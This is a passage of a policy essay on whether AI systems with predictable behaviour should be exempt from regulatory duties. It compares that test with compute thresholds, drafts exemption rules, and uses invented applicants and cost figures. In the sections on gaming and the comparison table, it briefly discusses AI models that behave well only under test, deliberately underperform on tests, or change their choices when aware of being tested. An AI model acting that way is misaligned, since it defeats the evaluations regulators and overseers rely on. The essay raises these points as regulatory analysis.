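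Volkswagen's losses exceeded $30 billion, but the prospect of punishment didn't stop it for about seven years. A start-up with little money has even less to fear from a large fine. Prosecutors may also struggle to prove that a developer knew its statement was false. The rule should therefore let the regulator withdraw the exemption if the statement turns out to be wrong, and reserve fines for companies that knew or should have known. Neither penalty helps with a fault like filter B's, which an honest developer could easily miss.

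### What each rule encourages developers to do

Compute thresholds are harder to game than predictability tests in one important respect. A developer who uses less compute to stay below a threshold usually gets a weaker model, although better algorithms are reducing that loss. If a system behaves well only under test, customers won't notice a difference, at least until something goes wrong, so a developer can game a predictability test with little sacrifice unless someone checks whether the result holds in use.

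The rules also reward different kinds of honest effort. To stay under a compute threshold, a company might look for more efficient training methods, which would not make its model's failures easier to foresee. To earn a predictability exemption, the router's company would restrict the outputs, pass doubtful complaints to staff and keep better records. Customers would benefit from those changes even if the company made them only to avoid regulation.

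An exemption also gives developers a reason to hide problems that they now publish. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested was most likely to affect the choices of its newest model. If a company could lose an exemption over such a result, it would have a reason to measure this awareness less carefully, or to train the model to show fewer signs of it whether or not the model's behaviour changed. A compute threshold creates no such incentive, because the number of operations stays the same whatever the company discloses. A regulator can reduce the problem by requiring further testing when a company discloses a weakness and refusing the exemption when the company has left one undisclosed.

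For the complaint router, the benefits of exemption probably outweigh the risks. Inspectors can submit complaints through its web form, check its decisions easily and repeat its fine-tuning. None of this is easy for a frontier model that works as an agent, and its developer would save far more by avoiding the systemic-risk duties. The compute threshold is a crude measure of such a model's danger, but it would be much harder for the developer to fake.

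## Writing the exemption and keeping it valid

The rule has to exempt the complaint router but not a frontier agent, without naming either. The draft below covers only systems with a stated operating domain, because nobody can yet bound the worst failure of a general-purpose model in open use.

1. A provider may apply for one version of a system, with a written operating domain. A developer may apply for a model only if it offers the model solely inside systems that restrict its outputs.
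2. The application names the outcomes that the provider claims to predict, who or what makes the forecast, and the worst credible failure. The regulator refuses any system that could kill or seriously injure someone, or cost people income they need to live on, unless a proof or a limit outside the model rules that out.
3. The provider submits a proof, or a statistical certificate for a failure limit that the regulator set beforehand. It adds calibration figures and results from unseen sites and later periods.
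4. An assessor chosen by the regulator repeats some of the tests on cases that the provider has never seen.
5. The regulator lifts a duty only where this evidence protects people at least as well as the duty would.
6. The provider still keeps records, reports incidents, protects the model from theft and pays for any harm it causes.
7. The exemption ends after two years, after a change outside an agreed plan, or when the regulator withdraws it.

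EU law already has a pattern for lifting duties one at a time, which is less generous than exempting a system outright. The July amendments to the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), add Article 2(13), which lets the Commission limit particular duties for AI in regulated products where other EU product law protects people at least as well. The overall level of protection must not fall, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the systems and duties.

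The regulator can exempt the router from testing for dangerous advice, because the output filter makes that test pointless. It can exempt the router from checks for discrimination only if the company has measured errors separately for groups such as customers who use translation software.

The regulator should choose the assessor because applicants would prefer a lenient one. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) notes that scholars have criticised the Act for relying on private bodies under contract to the providers they assess. The July amendments partly address this criticism by making the Commission responsible for assessing some of the systems that need outside assessment, including some that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission appoints a private body to act for it, but the provider still pays that body directly.

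*Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025), a price list from the British certification company BSI, includes an application fee that applicants pay in advance and don't get back if they fail. An assessor that charges such a fee earns something even if it refuses the applicant, though it may still want the applicant's next contract.

Assessors also need skills that match the kind of AI they assess. The amendments set separate codes for expert systems, for machine learning on text, images or sound, and for generative AI, so a body qualified only for camera systems could not assess a chatbot.

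### Three ways to combine predictability with size

The law could replace the size test with a predictability rule, so that every developer has the extra duties until it shows that its system meets the rule. It could keep exempting models below a compute threshold, as most laws do now, and also exempt larger models that are predictable. Or it could exempt only systems that are both small and predictable.

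If predictable behaviour replaced model size as the ground for exemption, regulators would lose an early filter and might first hear of a dangerous model when its developer applied for an exemption. They would also have many applications to assess. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) assumes that up to 7,425 companies might have to register high-risk AI, and that at most 1,485 of them could use the Article 6(3) exemption. If each application took an assessor ten working days (an invented figure), 1,485 applications would occupy about 67 assessors for a year, and 7,425 would occupy about 340. Replacing size would bring in many more applications than that, because most AI systems are not high-risk.

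Exempting large models that behave predictably keeps size as the early filter and attracts few applicants, but those few include the systems that are hardest to assess. It also leaves small models unchecked, although experiments on fine-tuning and backdoors give no reason to trust them more. Requiring both small size and predictability means small models are checked too, but it creates a great deal of work for small firms and rules out an exemption for any large model, even one that does a single harmless job.

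### Predictability, compute and capability compared

The table scores each criterion against the five standards that any test for deciding who carries duties should meet.

| Standard | Training compute | Capability tests | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to harm | Poor: developers now reach the frontier with less compute | Good: testers look for the dangerous ability itself | Fair: needs a limit on the worst failure, since harm can be predictable |
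| Time | Good: developers can estimate it before training | Fair: testers need a trained model | Poor: testers need the finished system and realistic inputs |
| Cost | Good: a short calculation | Poor: tests take scarce specialists | Good for a narrow task whose results are cheap to check, poor for rare failures |
| Checkability | Good: cloud providers can confirm it | Fair: outsiders need access to the model | Fair: outsiders can repeat tests of a narrow system, but can't cover every use of a general one |
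| Resistance to gaming | Fair: staying below a threshold costs some ability, though less than before | Fair: a weaker product loses customers, but a model may do worse only under test | Poor: behaving well only under test costs little unless inspectors check real use |

Compute would have the highest total score, but speed and low cost matter most in a first filter. When a regulator decides what one developer must do, the link to harm matters more, and compute is weakest on that criterion. A capability test helps to show how much damage a failure could do, while evidence of predictability shows whether anyone could foresee the failure. A regulator could therefore ask for less evidence of predictability for a system that can do little damage.

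### Four invented applicants

A bank scores loan applicants with a fixed formula. It gives 2 points for each year in the same job, to a maximum of 20 points, and 10 for owning a home. It takes off 15 for each missed payment, and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 20. A nurse who rents and changed hospitals last year gets 2 points, so the bank refuses her. Anyone can calculate that in advance, but nobody knows whether she would have repaid, because the bank never lent her the money. To find out how often it wrongly refuses people, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of those the formula rejects. Until it does, the regulator could exempt the bank from testing whether the formula gives stable results, but should keep its duties on discrimination and human review.

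A bank that scores credit applicants with a fixed formula may not need an exemption. The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office was planning a workshop to help determine whether credit-scoring systems count as AI under the EU AI Act. If fixed formulas don't count, applicants lose the Act's protection, no matter how unfair their scores are.

The water company's pump controller, a network of 300 neurons with five sensors, has the strongest case for exemption. The company proves that the tank can't overflow from any permitted starting level, and a separate program checks the proof. The regulator exempts the controller for that tank and pump.

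A shop fine-tunes a chatbot with 1 billion parameters to answer questions about household appliances. If the original developer used 10 trillion tokens, training took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the European threshold. In three of 4,603 test conversations, the chatbot gives advice that could start a fire. The regulator refuses the shop's application for an exemption. It would have refused even if the tests had found no dangerous advice, because a fire can kill. The shop could apply again if it let the model choose only from 300 answers that its engineers had written to be safe even in reply to the wrong question.

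The last applicant is an AI company that offers a frontier model only inside a service that assigns customs codes to goods. The software discards any output that isn't on the official list, and importers can correct a wrong code later. Customers can't get dangerous help from these codes, so the regulator can lift duties that concern misuse by customers. It should keep the duties to test the model for dangerous abilities and to protect it from theft, because a thief or the company's own staff could run the model without the customs software.

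| Applicant | Predictability replaces size | Way out for large models | Small size and predictability both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit formula | Some duties lifted | Free without applying | Some duties lifted |
| Pump controller | Exempt | Free without applying | Exempt |
| Appliance chatbot | Refused | Free without applying | Refused |
| Customs service | Some duties lifted | Some duties lifted | Refused because of size |

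The designs differ most on the chatbot, which the way out exempts even though the chatbot has the worst test results of the four. Requiring both has the opposite fault, because the developer of the customs service gains nothing by confining the model.

The table assumes a single set of duties. In the EU, credit scoring is high-risk because of its use, and the pump controller may be too. An exemption from the compute threshold would therefore not help either company. They would need a predictability condition in Article 6(3). The best arrangement is probably to combine an exemption for large models with such a condition for high-risk uses. This would still not cover the chatbot, but a legislator could do so with a rule on safety advice to consumers that applies regardless of model size.

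### What wrong decisions cost

Any test will exempt some systems that it should have stopped and keep regulating some that it should have exempted. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 1,000 providers apply and 50 of their systems are unfit. The test catches 90% of the unfit systems and passes 80% of the fit ones:

- Unfit: 50 × 0.9 = 45 refused, 5 exempt
- Fit: 950 × 0.8 = 760 exempt, 190 still regulated

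The regulator exempts 765 systems, and fewer than 1% of them are unfit. Whether that is good enough depends on what each mistake costs.

Published estimates of compliance costs vary widely and often come from interested parties. CEPS (2021), a think tank whose study fed into the Commission's estimates, put the cost of an entirely new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, correcting a claim of up to €400,000. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), an industry association that wants lighter rules, gives up to €319,000 at the start and €150,000 a year for a small firm with one high-risk system. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article in The Parliament Magazine, cites the German AI Association's figure of more than €200,000 for certification alone.

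Suppose an exemption saves the provider of a fit system €200,000 and each application costs €50,000 in tests. The 760 exemptions save €152 million and the tests cost €50 million, for a net saving of €102 million. The exemption breaks even if the five unfit systems cause an average of €20.4 million each in harm that the lifted duties would have prevented.

A stricter test might catch 98% of the unfit systems but pass only half of the fit ones. It would exempt 475 fit systems and one unfit system. The table gives the net result of each test in millions of euros, compared with having no exemption.

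| Harm from each unfit system | Original test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| €1 million | +97 | +44 |
| €20 million | +2 | +25 |
| €100 million | −398 | −55 |

The looser test is better for complaint routers, whose mistakes do little harm. If each unfit system causes more than about €14 million of harm, the stricter test is better, and above €45 million neither test is worth having. Gaming shifts these limits a lot. If developers learn to fool the original test so that it catches only half of the unfit systems, 25 pass and the break-even harm falls to about €4 million per unfit system.

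An exemption can be unfair even if its benefits exceed its harms, because providers keep the savings while other people are hurt. The draft rule therefore leaves liability in place. It also denies the exemption to systems that could kill, so regulators never have to weigh deaths against savings on compliance.

### Changes approved in advance

An exemption applies to the version of the system that the assessor tested. Providers will want to improve the system, but requiring a new application for every correction would discourage them from fixing faults.

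The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the same problem with medical devices that contain AI, and addresses it with the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer includes its intended changes in the first marketing application, and the FDA authorises them along with the device, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024). The plan should contain the modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The FDA finalised its guidance for AI in December 2024 and issued the latest version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. Once the plan is authorised, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, but Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI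 for Medical Devices*, note that other changes may still require one.

A plan for the router might let the company retrain it every three months on recent complaints, with the same base model and the same six outputs. The company would test each new version on the latest month's complaints and keep the old version ready in case the new one failed.

Every version should have to meet the original limit. Suppose the router misroutes 6% of complaints, the limit is 10%, and the plan accepts any update that is at most half a percentage point worse than the previous version. Nine updates could then raise the error rate to 10.5% without failing a check.

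An FDA plan exempts the manufacturer only from submitting a repeat application, and the device remains regulated throughout. The plan is a good precedent for handling changes, but it doesn't support exempting a system from other regulatory requirements.

The draft rule could treat changes as follows:

| Change | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|
| A fix outside the model that can't affect its inputs or outputs | Record it |
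| A change listed in the plan | Run the agreed tests and tell the regulator |
| Unlisted fine-tuning, a new base model, a new tool or a longer output list | Apply again, using the old version in the meantime |
| A supplier's update to a rented model | Treat it as a new base model |
| New kinds of input, with the system unchanged | Pass them to a person until tests cover them |

A company that rents a model over the internet may not notice when the supplier replaces it, so its contract should fix the version and require notice of any update.

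If the shop's chatbot writes its own answers, the shop should repeat the tests on unrelated subjects after each round of fine-tuning. The router's company can concentrate on routing errors at each office, because the router can't write answers.

The AI Act's transitional rules have a vaguer trigger. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the new requirements take effect must meet them only after "significant changes in their designs". Providers and regulators could argue for months about whether a round of fine-tuning is significant, and a list of the changes that count would settle most of those arguments beforehand.

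### Self-evolving safety components

European machinery law already treats changing behaviour as a reason for closer checks. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which applies from January 2027, lets manufacturers assess most machines themselves, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists six categories that need an outside assessor. Two concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machines with such systems built in.

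Suppose a saw has a camera and a neural network that stops the blade when a hand comes near. The manufacturer trained the network once, and its parameters never change. It is debatable whether the network is "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that it is, because the network's behaviour evolved during training and appears in operation. On that reading, most safety components that use machine learning need outside assessment.

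Intertek sells such services, but it has a point, because a network with fixed parameters can still fail in ways nobody foresaw. However, its reading makes "self-evolving" mean little more than "trained", a word legislators could have used. An exemption should avoid the term and separately require that the parameters cannot change after assessment and that someone can forecast the failures. The saw's network would meet the first requirement but might not meet the second.

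The July 2026 amendments kept the two categories but changed how the AI Act applies to machinery. Most of the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to AI in machines. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding safety requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For about 18 months before those requirements apply, the saw's manufacturer may therefore need an outside assessor.

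### Incident reports, expiry and withdrawal

Incident reports can show that a system has got worse even when nobody has changed it. Suppose the router's limit for serious errors is 1 in 1,000 and it handles 10,000 complaints a week. At the limit, it would make about ten serious errors a week. If the regulator investigates whenever it receives 20 or more reports in a week, chance alone will cause an investigation about once every five or six years. But if customers notice only half of the errors, the error rate can double and still produce ten reports a week. The company should therefore also check a random sample of complaints that nobody has queried.

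An exemption should have an expiry date, so that the provider has to show again that its system qualifies. Otherwise, the exemption continues until the regulator finds a reason to withdraw it. The renewal tests should use recent cases, because customers may have changed since the last tests. A two-year exemption suits a task that changes slowly, such as routing, but for a new kind of system, the 12 months that Utah allowed for its acne pilot would be safer.

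A drafter can use the new Article 75b of the AI Act as a model for withdrawing an exemption early. It lets the Commission's AI Office accept binding commitments from a company under investigation and close the case. The office can reopen the case if the facts have materially changed, if the company breaks its commitments, or if it gave incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. All three grounds suit an exemption, and none requires showing that the company lied. A drafter should add a fourth ground for flaws in the method of proof, such as an error in the verifier that checked the pump controller.

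The duties come back when the exemption ends. A company that stopped keeping records two years earlier couldn't quickly recreate them, so it would have to shut the system down or break the law. Keeping records throughout the exemption avoids this and gives investigators evidence to examine after an accident. The regulator could give the company a few months to resume its other duties, unless the system is doing serious harm.

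### Missing standards and scarce assessors

Anyone running this scheme in the EU would soon need agreed test methods, most of which don't exist. A company that follows a harmonised standard, a technical standard the EU has formally recognised, can presume it meets the matching legal requirement. The European Parliament's research service reports that the standards bodies missed April and August 2025 deadlines for the standards on high-risk AI. By October 2026 they had completed one and were still developing the rest.

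That standard, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), published by CEN-CENELEC, the bodies that wrote the standard, calls it one of the first building blocks, to be followed by others on subjects such as risk management, cybersecurity and logging. EN 18286 covers a provider's quality management, including governance and documentation, and a company could have excellent procedures for these without knowing how often its router fails.

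For general-purpose models, the Commission had not requested standards by October. It points developers to a code of practice, but following the code doesn't create a presumption of compliance.

European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness in how the standards bodies work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026, published on 27 November). Openness would matter even more if those bodies set failure limits, because the limits would determine how much harm the public has to accept.

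Missing standards also raise costs. The Commission's staff estimated that verifying high-risk systems would cost about €100 million a year if standards are available, and that compliance and verification would cost 34% more without them. The 34% figure comes from a survey in which 40% of respondents gave no figure, and it appears to count them as expecting no increase. Excluding those respondents raises the estimate to about 57%.

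Finding an assessor may be harder than paying for one. According to the Future of Life Institute, outside assessment under the AI Act applies only to some biometric systems and to AI in regulated products. Few bodies have therefore had a reason to prepare. BSI was still working towards its designation when it published its fees. Team-NB, an association of bodies that assess medical devices, warned in 2026 that designation might not begin until early 2027 and said it expected bottlenecks. Its members have an interest in easier designation, but the timetable supports their warning. Existing assessors of regulated products have until 28 January 2028 to apply, about six months before the rules for AI in those products take effect.

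A predictability exemption introduced in those years would compete for the same people. The regulator would do better to start with systems its own staff can check, such as a pump controller with a proof or a router with six possible answers.
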